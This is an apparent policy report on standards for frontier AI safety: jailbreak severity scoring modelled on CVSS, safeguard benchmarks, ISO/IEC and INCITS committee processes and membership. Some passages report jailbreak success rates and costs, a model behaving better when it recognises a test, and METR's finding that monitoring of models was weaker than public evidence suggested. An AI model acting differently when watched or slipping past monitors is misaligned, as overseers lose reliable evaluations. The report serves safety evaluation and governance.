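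Capability gain also depends on the date of the rating. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that could find the flaw then would have scored high because, in the example, no other tool could. Today every scanner detects it, and the same behaviour scores zero. Scoring against current tools is reasonable for setting priorities, but it brings back the risk creep of a marginal baseline. Once one company releases a capable model with poor safeguards, jailbreaks of other companies' models receive lower severity scores. A standard could require raters to record the date and the tools they compared with, so that later readers can tell whether a score fell because safeguards improved or because the baseline moved.

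Anthropic's draft covers only cybersecurity, so biological weapons would need a separate rubric. A more important limitation for a standard is that the scale rates only jailbreaks that someone has found. A company with no reported jailbreaks above CJS-1 may have excellent safeguards, or few people may have tried to get around them.

It is also unclear who would assign the score. Researchers can report possible jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a security reporting platform, and Anthropic reviews the reports itself. Its draft does not name anyone outside the company to settle disputes. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, co-written by Adam Gleave, says that companies listen to reports but contest their severity, set their own timetables for fixes and do not guarantee to act. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many of these companies, so outsiders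 with fewer contacts probably fare worse. Researchers also have an incentive to seek a higher score, which brings more attention and perhaps a larger reward. A standard could have both sides publish a score and let a third party decide when the scores differ by a level or more.

### What happened with software flaws

The Forum's model is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. Before CVSS, each software vendor used its own severity labels. A working group of the National Infrastructure Advisory Council, which advised the US president, brought in experts from companies such as Cisco and Microsoft and published the first version in 2005. The council then handed the system to the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an association of people who respond to computer attacks. FIRST still owns CVSS and published version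 4.0 in 2023.

CVSS scores came to matter because other organisations used them. The US National Vulnerability Database began attaching them to published flaws. The payment card industry's security council then ruled that a merchant generally fails its external security scan if the scan finds a flaw scoring 4.0 or higher. In 2011 the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, adopted CVSS as a formal recommendation, X.1521. Security teams had been using CVSS for six years by then, and the recommendation largely repeated FIRST's text.

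FIRST's scores do not determine which flaws a business may tolerate. The card companies chose 4.0 for their own purposes, and they could enforce it because merchants need to accept cards. A jailbreak scale could work the same way. The Forum would maintain the rubric, and a government, insurer or large customer would set the requirements, for example that a developer must fix any CJS-3 finding within a week.

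Raters of software flaws still disagree after all this practice. Julia Wunder and colleagues surveyed 196 CVSS users for *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) and found that they rated some very common types of flaw inconsistently. When 59 of them rated the same flaws again in a follow-up survey, 68% gave different severity ratings. Most knew about the system's problems and still found it useful. That seems fair for a tool used to decide what to patch first, but the inconsistency is more worrying if a small difference in score determines whether a company passes an audit.

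Jailbreaks will probably be harder to rate consistently than software flaws. A second rater can install the affected version of a program and test the flaw. A jailbreak may work on only one attempt in five, and a developer can change its filters overnight, after which nobody outside can reproduce the finding. The main CVSS score also leaves changing circumstances to separate measures, whereas Anthropic's capability gain combines fixed and changing factors. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* points out that AI developers could learn from software security's two decades of experience. A sensible first step would be to score fixed and changing factors separately.

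### Measuring the whole safeguard

Several organisations now measure how well safeguards hold overall, which is closer to what "sufficient" is meant to describe. The testing company Gray Swan publishes estimates for 54 models of the chance that a model's safeguards break within one attempt. In November 2026 its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put that chance at 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra when the attacker wanted help with chemical weapons.

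Attackers can try again, so both figures matter even though they look small. If each attempt has a chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. After 50 attempts, it would be about 95% for the Gemini model and 51% for Astra. Real attempts are not independent, since some requests fail every time. A developer that monitors use might also ban the account after the tenth attempt. A standard would therefore have to specify how many attempts an attacker gets and whether monitoring is on during the test.

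FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) instead measures how much it costs to jailbreak a model reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Of the four models tested, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the testers' attempts. A regulator can understand a limit in dollars, but the figure depends on the testers' skill and will fall as attackers share better tools.

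FAR.AI also published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which lists only defences that some developers already use in their products. This is the easiest replacement for "sufficient" to audit, because an assessor can check whether each defence is present. It is also hard to call the list impractical when every defence on it is already in use. The standard would raise the weakest companies to a level others have reached, but it would give the leaders no reason to improve, and a listed defence can be present but work badly.

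Any measure of safeguards also has to count wrongly blocked requests, since a model that refuses everything cannot be jailbroken. *Toward a safer future* (2026), from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, therefore presents an index that combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones. For cybersecurity, Anthropic has published the four groups into which its Fable 5 filters sort requests, along with the intended result for each, and an auditor could use these directly.

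| Group | Examples | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until the company can limit access to known good users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, but block a large share as a safety margin |
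| Benign | Secure coding, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow |

"Safety margin" here means the harmless or low-risk requests that a company blocks to be more confident of catching harmful ones. Anthropic set a wider margin for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A standard could require developers to report the share of requests blocked in each group, so customers could see how much harmless or low-risk use a company had blocked to reach its refusal rate.

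### What ISO/IEC 42119-8 would settle

These testers use different attacks, numbers of attempts and definitions of a break, so their results can't be compared. The draft standard ISO/IEC 42119-8, part of a series on testing AI systems, is meant to make such testing more consistent. It covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule, and red teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system misbehave. MLCommons, an engineering consortium that builds benchmarks and contributes to the draft, says the standard gives guidance on constructing benchmarks and assessing generative AI that responds to prompts, including how to evaluate its safety.

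Part 2 of the series, on testing techniques, and part 3, on verification and validation, have reached the publication stage. Part 8 was still in development in May 2026, when Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026) introduced Gealy as the editor of part 8. He works for SaferAI, a French nonprofit that models AI risks, and spent fifteen years as an engineer testing and operating spacecraft. The person who prepares each draft and adds the changes that the experts agree on therefore does not work for a frontier developer. MLCommons, which remarks that "standards are made by those in the room", has an interest in the outcome because parts 2 and 3 cite its benchmarks as examples.

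A good test standard would specify how testers choose their attacks, how many attempts they make, how much time and skill the red team has, and which safeguards are running. It would also specify how testers decide whether an answer is harmful, since errors there affect the results. For example, MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark measures a "Resilience Gap", the difference between a system's safety scores with and without attacks. In the first results, 35 of 39 text models got a lower grade under attack. But another AI model judges the answers, and MLCommons reports that this judge has a false-safe rate of 17.1% and a false-unsafe rate of 29.7%.

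If these rates are the share of harmful answers that the judge passes and the share of harmless ones that it flags, the judge would flag 0.05 × 0.829 + 0.95 × 0.297, or about 32.4%, of the answers from a model that gives harmful answers 5% of the time. For a model that gives them three times as often, the figure would be about 37.7%, only about five points higher. Testers can correct for known errors, but only if the judge makes them at the same rate for every model. A standard could require testers to check a sample of each model's answers by hand and publish the judge's error rates.

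ISO/IEC 42119-8 covers how to test but not what result is safe enough. That makes agreement easier, because a company with weak safeguards can vote for a common method without losing anything immediately. If the standard set a pass mark, the company's customers would see that it had failed. Setting a pass mark also requires deciding how much risk is acceptable, which is better left to legislators or regulators. CVSS developed in the same order, as the scale came first and the card companies set their limit later.

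Agreeing on a method will still involve some argument about results. How dangerous the same model looks depends on whether testers get one attempt or 50, and each company will notice which choice suits it. The method still has to come first, because a limit of 2% has no meaning until someone defines what it is a percentage of.

### Tests that stop working

When the best models all score close to the maximum on a benchmark, it is saturated and can no longer distinguish between them. A model that resists all 300 attacks in a test could still have a true failure rate as high as 1%, by the usual statistical rule of dividing three by the number of trials, while another model with the same perfect score might fail once in 10,000 attempts. Developers can also train a model against known attacks, which improves its score faster than its resistance to new ones.

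Gray Swan keeps its test items private and collects new attacks through public competitions. MLCommons does not disclose its specific attacks either. These practices keep the tests useful for longer, but they also make it harder for a developer to challenge a bad result. A committee that takes three years to finish a standard should not print the attacks in it. It could instead standardise how testers collect and retire attacks, and leave the current set with an independent body, as it might with a confidential set of biology tasks for uplift trials.

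Saturation is a bigger problem for a pass mark than for a test method. A developer aiming for a fixed score on a fixed test will eventually reach it, and the certificate won't show whether the safeguards improved or the test became outdated.

A different problem is that a model may behave better when its input looks like an evaluation. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote that it thought it was being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to that recognition, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. Running more attempts does not correct this bias, because it affects every attempt. A separate filter that blocks dangerous requests is less affected, because it applies the same rule to testers and customers. The problem is worst in tests of whether a model will deceive its developer or act against instructions. For these tests, a standard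 could have testers use recorded real tasks, report how often the model mentioned being tested, and repeat part of the test with those internal signals suppressed.

### What METR could check from outside

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. On 20 October METR published a review of the part of Anthropic's risk report that covers this risk. METR's best guess was that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

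METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led METR to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone relying on the published report would therefore have overestimated one of the main safeguards. An outside check can work, but it depends heavily on what the company agrees to show. This one worked without a pass mark, by having experts read an argument and identify where it failed.

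METR's earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* went further, using non-public material to examine the claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing catastrophe by automating research. It concluded that the February report did not adequately support this claim. By May, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to change the public report as discussed in an updated review. Anthropic had no duty to do so, and a company that disliked such criticism could choose another reviewer or none.

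A standard could make this kind of review routine by giving the reviewer a right to see the evidence and publish a conclusion. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, contains a useful model for handling confidential evidence. It states that, except where noted, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Readers cannot see the redacted material, but they know that an independent reviewer has seen it and judged whether it matters.

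Some claims about monitoring could also be expressed as numbers. A reviewer could plant harmful actions in an agent's work and count how many the monitor catches. By the rule of three, the monitor would have to catch about 300 planted actions without a miss to support a developer's claim that it misses fewer than 1%. The reviewer would have to write these actions, because staff who know the monitor well would tend to plant the kinds of actions it already catches.

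## The US project for a frontier AI risk standard, INCITS 594

INCITS 594 is a US project to write a formal standard for managing severe risks from frontier AI. It is the most direct attempt so far to turn developers' published frameworks into a text that outsiders can help write and vote on. If the project succeeds, the result will become an American National Standard, a label that ANSI gives only to documents whose drafters followed its rules on fair procedure.

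### The project so far

On 16 June 2026, ANSI invited companies, government bodies, universities and civil society groups to join the INCITS 594 project (*Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management*, 2026). The planned standard is called *Information Technology—Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI*. It will cover the most advanced general-purpose systems and their risks to public safety and security, such as advanced cyberattacks and biological threats, "across the full risk management lifecycle". The InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS), which ANSI accredits, runs the project. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, sponsors INCITS and provides its secretariat.

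In the same notice, Chris Meserole, who leads the Frontier Model Forum, said the standard would keep risk management up to date with the technology. ANSI did not say who had proposed the project or who had joined it. INCITS's *Organization, Policies and Procedures* (2021) lets anyone propose a standard, even from outside INCITS. The Forum seems most likely to have proposed this one, because it lists support for standards development among its core mandates and Meserole has been the project's most visible advocate. A company on the committee could have done so instead.

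INCITS takes a standard through seven milestones: approval of the proposal, public notice, drafting, public review, approval by its Executive Board, approval by ANSI, and publication. It assigns a number only after approving a proposal, so INCITS 594 had passed the first milestone by June. The call for participants is part of the second, public notice. The draft agenda for ANSI's July summit, *Accelerating the Digital Economy through AI and Quantum* (2026), referred to a "newly approved framework", but ANSI almost certainly meant that the project had been approved, since its June notice said the text was still to be developed. Drafting may go quickly because INCITS accepts contributions from any source, including a complete candidate standard.

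Meserole moderated a session on the project at the summit in Denver on 29 July. The panellists were Jesse Dunietz of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Kim Lucy of Microsoft and Deepika Raman of UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity. ANSI's *Accelerating the Digital Economy* (2026) summarises the morning's discussions without attributing remarks to individuals. Speakers considered how capability thresholds and threat modelling could substitute for data that does not exist yet, how to word a standard so that it lasts, and how to assess conformity when developers keep updating and retraining their systems.

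It is hard to write a requirement that is both durable and easy to check. "The developer shall assess biological risk before release" could stay in a standard for decades, but almost any assessment would satisfy it. A clause that names a trial, a toolset and a 7-point limit is easy to check but will soon need revising. INCITS drafters must follow the same ISO/IEC wording rules that exclude phrases like "significantly help" from requirements, so they cannot simply copy the companies' thresholds. They could put test methods in an annex and revise them under ANSI's "continuous maintenance", which keeps a standard open to proposed changes at any time, though each substantive change still needs public comment.

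### Following one objection through the process

ANSI's *Essential Requirements* (2025) set minimum rules of due process, and ANSI (2026) confirmed in February that they remain in effect unchanged. INCITS adds its own procedures. Some details of the 2021 edition of these procedures may have changed, because INCITS took comments on a revision until January 2026.

A biosecurity nonprofit that objected to a draft clause, such as one letting each developer choose its own pass mark for biological uplift, could join the technical committee. ANSI requires participation to be open to everyone with a direct and material interest and forbids undue financial barriers. The nonprofit would pay a fee and normally gain a vote at its second meeting. Each organisation gets one vote, whatever its size.

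If the nonprofit fails to change the clause in committee, it can object again during INCITS's 60-day public review, even if it is not a member. The committee must either change the draft or explain why it will not, in a written reply approved by vote. The nonprofit then has 20 working days to say that it is still dissatisfied, and INCITS treats silence as agreement. A substantive change sends the draft back for another public review. Otherwise, the unresolved objection goes with the draft to the Executive Board, whose members can change their votes after reading it, and later to ANSI.

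Consensus does not require the nonprofit's consent. For many important decisions, INCITS requires approval from two-thirds of those voting yes or no, and the yes votes must also be a majority of all voting members. Under this rule, no single developer or critic can veto a clause for being too strict or too weak.

The nonprofit can also appeal, but only about procedure. If the committee never answered its comment, a three-person panel could send the matter back. If the committee replied that a common limit was premature and then outvoted the nonprofit, the appeal would probably fail, because INCITS "will not hear technical appeals". ANSI's own appeals cover whether a technical issue received due process, but do not decide what the limit should be.

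This is still more than critics get when a company revises its own framework. Anthropic, for example, did not have to give anyone a written reply or a vote when it reworded its novel-weapons threshold two weeks before releasing Mythos 5.

### Balance on a 24-seat committee

ANSI's one-third limit on any interest category applies only to bodies that deal with safety-related standards. On other bodies, no category should hold a majority. On a 24-seat body, one category could therefore hold at most 8 seats if the body deals with safety-related standards, and 12 if it doesn't.

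A standard about risks to public safety ought to count as safety-related. INCITS repeats both tests in a footnote but does not state which it applies to its own work, and ANSI's notice about INCITS 594 does not settle the question. Either test applies to the Executive Board, which formally reaches consensus, not to the technical committee that drafts the text and advises the board. INCITS could therefore satisfy the rule even if developers made up most of the drafting committee.

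The categories matter as much as the limit. INCITS divides producers into those that mainly make hardware, those that mainly make software and those that make both. A hypothetical board of 24 might look like this.

| Interest category | Seats | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Producers of software | 8 | 33.3% |
| Producers of both | 5 | 20.8% |
| Producers of hardware | 3 | 12.5% |
| Users | 3 | 12.5% |
| Government | 2 | 8.3% |
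| Academic institutions | 1 | 4.2% |
| Service providers | 1 | 4.2% |
| Consortia | 1 | 4.2% |

No category has more than 8 seats, so the board passes the stricter test. But producers hold 16 seats altogether, exactly two-thirds of the total, and the board would fail both tests if they were counted as one category. If final approval follows INCITS's two-thirds rule, producers could adopt a standard that every user, official and academic on the board opposed.

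If all producers together were limited to 8 seats, however, they would need 8 votes from other groups to adopt a text, and they could not block one that the other 16 members all supported. But if even one of those 16 abstained, the producers could block the text, because a vote of 15 to 8 is only 65% in favour.

ANSI forbids standards bodies from creating categories to avoid the balance rule. INCITS could fairly answer that its categories serve its work on information technology in general, but they suit frontier AI badly. Applicants declare their own category, so Anthropic might register as a software producer and Google as a producer of both, although the standard would affect them in much the same way. The Forum could take another seat as a consortium, and INCITS allows a consortium's representative to work for a company that already has a vote. It is stricter with consultants, who must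 declare that no voting member is funding their participation.

ANSI requires a test for dominance only if an affected party claims in writing that one organisation or interest dominated the process. If a body lacks balance, ANSI requires it to reach out to the missing groups, which may not have the staff or money to take part. For INCITS 594, it would be better to count frontier developers and the associations they fund as one category and to publish the totals before the final vote.

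### What votes cannot supply

A balanced board can still lack the knowledge to judge a draft. In April 2024, the participants listed on INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence* page included Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, John Deere, Visa, two universities, several federal agencies and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that supports research on risks to humanity's survival. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were not on the list. The list may have been incomplete, since Google was also missing even though INCITS's *AI* page named a Google employee as the committee's vice-chair. Membership has probably changed since then. But a committee like that would have plenty of experience building and buying software and much less experience testing whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

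Bringing in more frontier developers would help with this problem, but it would also make the committee depend on them. Suppose a draft requires a full uplift trial every six months. One developer says its internal tests predict the trials' results well enough to make half of the trials unnecessary, and two competitors agree. All three keep the data confidential. A professor on the committee can vote against the change but cannot show that the companies are wrong. Because the professor had a fair hearing, this would probably not count as dominance, which ANSI defines as superior influence that excludes fair consideration of other views.

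The committee could reduce this advantage by giving weight to confidential evidence only after an independent evaluator had examined it and reported whether it supported the claim. METR has done something similar when judging whether companies' redactions mattered to its conclusions. Government testers could also bring their own results.

Developers will not always vote together. Several of the frameworks that METR compared lack a commitment to full elicitation or conditions for halting development. A requirement to include both would force those companies to change their policies, giving them a reason to ask for "should" instead of "shall", which turns a requirement into a recommendation. Companies with stricter frameworks would have little to add and might oppose the weaker wording, since a common requirement would place similar burdens on all developers. If developers split, users and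 academics could have real influence.

### Two possible source texts

The Frontier Model Forum has already written much of what the committee needs. Its *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* lists publications from an October 2023 brief on red teaming to the June 2025 report on risk taxonomy and thresholds. The workstream's aims include standardised evaluation protocols, reporting requirements and methods for testing safeguards. The Forum's member firms fund it through fees and supply the representatives on its operating board. The Forum says it does not lobby, but drafting a standard can influence later rules as much as lobbying for them.

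UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, where Raman is a research fellow, offers an alternative, a risk-management profile for general-purpose AI. The profile is a set of practices and controls mainly for developers of large, state-of-the-art models. It builds on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and on ISO/IEC 23894, the international guidance on AI risk. A company that already uses either document could add the profile's controls to its existing records, and auditors would recognise the structure.

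The two sources would lead to different standards. The Forum focuses on severe risks to public safety and security, especially chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats. Its reports follow developers' existing process, from capability assessment to thresholds and then safeguards. The Berkeley profile covers those risks and others, such as disinformation and violations of fundamental rights. It recommends that developers set limits on unacceptable risk and check the most important controls when deciding whether to proceed with a model.

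For misuse of biology, the Forum's reports are more useful to a committee because they discuss the choice of baseline and the trade-offs between kinds of threshold. The Berkeley profile is stronger on who is responsible and when a company should decide not to go ahead. But it is also broad, and a standard with dozens of controls for every kind of harm could let a company meet the easy ones and appear well run while its biological testing remained poor. The project's title refers to "unique risks", which supports a narrower text, and ANSI's draft agenda described the framework as drawing on processes that leading developers had published. A sensible draft would take its testing clauses from the Forum and its rules for decisions from Berkeley, though the committee would still have to find the pass marks elsewhere.

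The standard would also need its own definition of frontier AI. For membership purposes, the Forum counts a model as frontier if it outperforms all other models that have been in wide use for at least 12 months. Under that definition, a model stops being frontier once a better one has been in wide use for a year. The older model can still help an attacker as much as before, so the standard's safeguards should apply for as long as people can use the model.

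### What could give the standard force

California's Senate Bill 53 provides the clearest legal connection. It requires developers to address national standards in their frameworks, and INCITS 594 would be one of those standards once ANSI approved it. Developers must also address industry-consensus best practices. The Forum's reports could arguably count as such practices already, so they may matter to regulators before the committee finishes the standard.

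A developer could satisfy this duty by explaining that it had considered INCITS 594 and preferred its own methods. But SB 53 holds large developers to their published frameworks, and California's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A large developer that promised in its framework to conform to the standard and then skipped the standard's trials could face such a penalty. This gives the law some force, but it also gives cautious lawyers a reason to advise developers to promise less.

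Three states had frontier safety framework statutes by August 2026, according to the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). Congress may replace these laws. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), OpenAI proposed in June that Congress write California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 into federal law and then preempt the states. If it did, the legal role of INCITS 594 would depend on whether Congress kept the reference to standards.

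The White House's National Policy Framework, which ANSI (2026) quoted in March, recommended "industry-led standards" and no new federal rulemaking body for AI. That improves the prospects of projects like INCITS 594 but leaves open who would check compliance. To find ways to strengthen security at AI developers, RAND drew on regimes in the nuclear, chemical and healthcare sectors that enforce their security standards. INCITS has no comparable power to enforce the standards it writes.

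Customers could apply some of that pressure by requiring developers, in their contracts, to meet named clauses of INCITS 594 and undergo an outside audit. Those contracts would be much easier to enforce if the clauses contained firm requirements. Insurers could offer better terms to developers that conform to the standard. They have few past losses from which to estimate how much conformity lowers the risk of a catastrophe, so at first they would probably treat a certificate as a sign of competent management.

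Both an injured person and the developer could cite the standard in court as evidence of what reasonable care required. A court could still find the industry's usual practice inadequate, as in the *T.J. Hooper* case, but a document that ANSI approved after public review may impress a jury. If the committee adopts weak requirements, careless developers will have a better defence than they have now.

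## ISO/IEC work on AI safety and who sits on the committee

While INCITS prepares a US standard, the international committee ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42) is studying whether to write its own standard on the safety of AI models, systems and applications. SC 42 has handled AI for ISO and IEC since 2018. James Gealy of SaferAI, the editor of ISO/IEC 42119-8, leads the study. An international standard could reach developers in countries where a US standard would not, but companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have played little part in SC 42's work so far.

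### The proposed safety standard

The study is a preliminary work item (PWI), and little about it is public beyond its title and leader. Z/Yen described it as new in May 2026, so SC 42 may have registered it at its Singapore meeting that April. Indiplomacy (2026) said the meeting would bring together more than 250 experts from over 35 countries.

The title suggests a very broad scope. A model is the trained network, a system adds filters and tools, and an application could be anything from a chatbot to hospital scheduling software. A clause on biological uplift makes sense for a frontier model but not for scheduling software. If one text has to cover all three, the committee will probably agree only on general wording, so a separate part for frontier models would be better.

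To turn the study into a project, a national body or SC 42 itself must submit a proposal with a scope, a justification and a project leader. A company cannot submit one. SC 42 had 49 participating members in September 2025, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025). The usual two-thirds majority would take 33 votes if all members voted, but only 20 if 19 abstained. In a committee of this size, at least five of the countries in favour must also name an expert to work on the draft. ISO ignores a vote against the proposal unless the country gives its reasons.

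A committee with more than 800 experts can easily meet the requirement for five, but the rule does not require them to have any particular knowledge. The project would go ahead even if five countries each named a consultant who had never tested a model for dangerous abilities.

Each national body has its own way of deciding how to vote. The British committee published the scope of an earlier SC 42 proposal, on functional safety, and invited comments through BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* page. A researcher or developer could use a similar consultation to influence Britain's position on the safety proposal without joining the committee.

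Earlier SC 42 studies suggest how long a safety standard might take. SC 42 approved a PWI on the data life cycle in spring 2021 and agreed that October to put it to a vote, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024). The standard, ISO/IEC 8183, was published in mid-2023. A study on ethical and societal concerns took a year to reach a vote. At the pace of ISO/IEC 8183, a safety standard could appear in mid-2028. But most proposals in ISO's *New work items* (2026) list for August have a 36-month timetable, which would mean late 2029 or 2030. The list shows no SC 42 proposal out for a vote, though the committee usually decides whether to hold such votes at its spring and autumn meetings.

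The safety study also has to compete for experts' time. SC 42 had 61 active projects in September 2025, 17 of them added within a year. Frontier risks were not a priority. The business plan mentions a "potential AGI related topic" (AGI means AI that matches people at most tasks), but only among one group's ideas for work five or more years away.

Early opposition does not necessarily stop a proposal. In October 2024, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) recorded objections from Germany and the United Kingdom to one proposed project, but still supported a nominee for editor and chose a working group in case the project passed.

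### Comparing company frameworks with ISO and IEC documents

Gealy has already co-written a paper that sketches what a frontier safety standard could contain. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with three main international documents. ISO 31000 gives guidance on managing any kind of risk, and ISO/IEC 23894 adapts it to AI. ISO/IEC Guide 51 covers how committees should deal with safety when they write standards. None of the 23 researchers who wrote the paper listed a frontier developer as their employer.

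The researchers went through the stages of risk management, from assigning responsibility to choosing safeguards, and looked for what each side covered that the other left out. They did not score the frameworks or check what companies do in practice, so a gap may mean only that a company does not publish that step. They used the frameworks of early 2025, and Anthropic has since moved away from the fixed sets of safeguards those frameworks describe.

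The basic structure is similar on both sides. Senior people are responsible for risk, outsiders give advice, and the organisation compares its findings with a limit before deciding what to do. This makes the texts easier to combine.

The frameworks are more specific about frontier AI. Their capability thresholds link test results to decisions the company set in advance. Meta, for example, ties its thresholds to three options: stop development, do not release, or release. Microsoft first looks for early signs of a dangerous ability and runs deeper tests only if it finds them. Guide 51's detailed section on risk analysis does not include this step. Some companies also give the model extra tools during testing, because users will do the same. Several frameworks provide for incident reports, which none of the three international documents explicitly addresses. SC 42 has since started a project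 on data for reporting AI incidents, which ISO lists as ISO/IEC AWI 25870.

The frameworks are weaker on identifying risks that nobody has listed yet. Most start with a fixed set, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, whereas under ISO 31000 an organisation should search widely for sources of risk and consider the limits of its own knowledge. Meta comes closer to this than most by holding workshops with outside experts to look for new threats.

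Most frameworks also leave the meaning of "risk" implicit, and international standards define it in different ways. ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which could include releasing a product on time. Safety standards such as ISO 14971, for medical devices, define it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A frontier safety standard should use the second definition. Otherwise, a developer could count a delayed launch as a risk to weigh against a possible attack.

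AI developers rarely explain how much harm a threshold represents. In aviation, regulators require catastrophic failures to occur less than once per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight. Frontier frameworks have no comparable figure, so nobody can tell whether a "High" rating represents the same amount of harm in two different areas. As an invented example, suppose a model at the biological threshold adds a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people, and a model at the cyber threshold adds a 1 in 50 annual chance of one that kills 1,000. The expected losses are 100 and 20 deaths a year, although both models have the same rating. Real estimates would be very uncertain, but a developer that had to write them down would at least notice such a difference.

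The frameworks also have gaps in accountability and follow-up. Under ISO 31000, managers handle risk, a separate body oversees them, and top management should provide enough staff and money. Most developers name someone in charge in their frameworks but are vague about resources. They also promise updates without explaining how they will judge whether their risk management works. Ziosi and colleagues suggest monitoring how customers use deployed models, because a developer cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose model.

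The following table combines the two sides. The requirements in the last column are invented examples.

| Stage | From company frameworks | From ISO and IEC documents | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | A named officer or safety group | Separate oversight and enough resources | The board shall review the safety-testing budget every year |
| Risk criteria | Capability thresholds | Severity, likelihood and reasons | The developer shall state the harm and probability behind each threshold |
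| Finding risks | Models of known threats | A wide search that admits limits of knowledge | The developer shall record new risks it considered and why it excluded any |
| Analysis | Model evaluations, with early tests that trigger deeper ones | Several methods, including a check of existing safeguards | The developer shall use at least one other method and explain how it combined the results |
| Decision | Options set in advance, such as withholding a model | Judgements before and after safeguards | The developer shall record both judgements before release |
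| Safeguards | Refusal training, misuse filters, staged release | Safer design first, then a check of remaining risk | The developer shall explain why it could not remove the danger by design |
| Review | Regular updates | Continual improvement and monitoring | The developer shall compare its predictions with reported incidents every year |

The requirement on safer design might change practice the most. Guide 51 ranks three ways of reducing risk: design the danger out, add protective devices, and warn the user. For a language model, designing the danger out could mean removing material on dangerous pathogens from the training data, while a misuse filter is a protective device. A developer that relied on filters would have to explain why it had not removed the material. It might have a good reason, such as that medical researchers need the same knowledge, but an auditor could read the explanation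 and an outside expert could challenge it.

Like other process requirements, those in the table would not limit how much risk a developer may accept, because Ziosi and colleagues ask developers to justify their thresholds but do not propose common ones. SC 42 also could not create these requirements by merging the existing documents, because ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 contain guidance, not requirements, and Guide 51 is written for standards committees. Someone would have to write new "shall" clauses, and committee members would decide how strict to make them.

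### What the membership records show

SC 42 lists its chair and working-group leaders by country but not by employer. The chair is American, and the leaders come from countries including Ireland, Japan, Britain and China. The companies that send experts are easier to find in the records of national mirror committees, though these are incomplete. The April 2024 list for the US committee, which INCITS runs, did not include OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta. The Bureau of Indian Standards, India's member of ISO, named experts from Infosys, Engineers India and a public testing agency in 2024. It noted "No further response" beside the names of several people who had offered to help, so a membership list can overstate how many people do the work.

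The most detailed count is for CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, the European committee on AI. It is separate from SC 42, but the two cooperate and share some experts, including Gealy. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) identified 143 people who said online, mainly on LinkedIn, that they were involved in JTC 21.

| Background | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
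| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Other or not broken down | 29 | 20% |

The observatory campaigns against corporate influence, and its method misses anyone who does not advertise their role. Consultants probably advertise theirs more than civil servants do. But its overall finding is credible, because the Commission told the observatory that industry still represents the majority of participants. The Commission called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards.

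More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, most of which had only one person on the committee. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei, the only Chinese company in the count, had four current employees each. Amazon had two and Google at least one. OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear in the observatory's breakdown of companies.

From these figures, the missing frontier developers seem to be those whose main business is frontier models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Google, Microsoft and Amazon also develop frontier models and have published safety frameworks, but they have experienced standards staff. Even so, a large firm's presence is weak evidence of relevant expertise, since a Google employee who has spent a decade on cloud standards may never have worked with the people at Google DeepMind who test models for biological risks.

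For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 people who write, use or compete with AI standards. Some said that large technology companies place experts in several national committees, which lets one company influence several countries' votes. By contrast, interviewees described OpenAI and other advanced AI companies as "largely absent". Roberts and Ziosi do not say how many interviewees held this view. Their case study concerned fairness in language models, not catastrophic risk, so people who work on bias standards may not know who attends a group on model testing.

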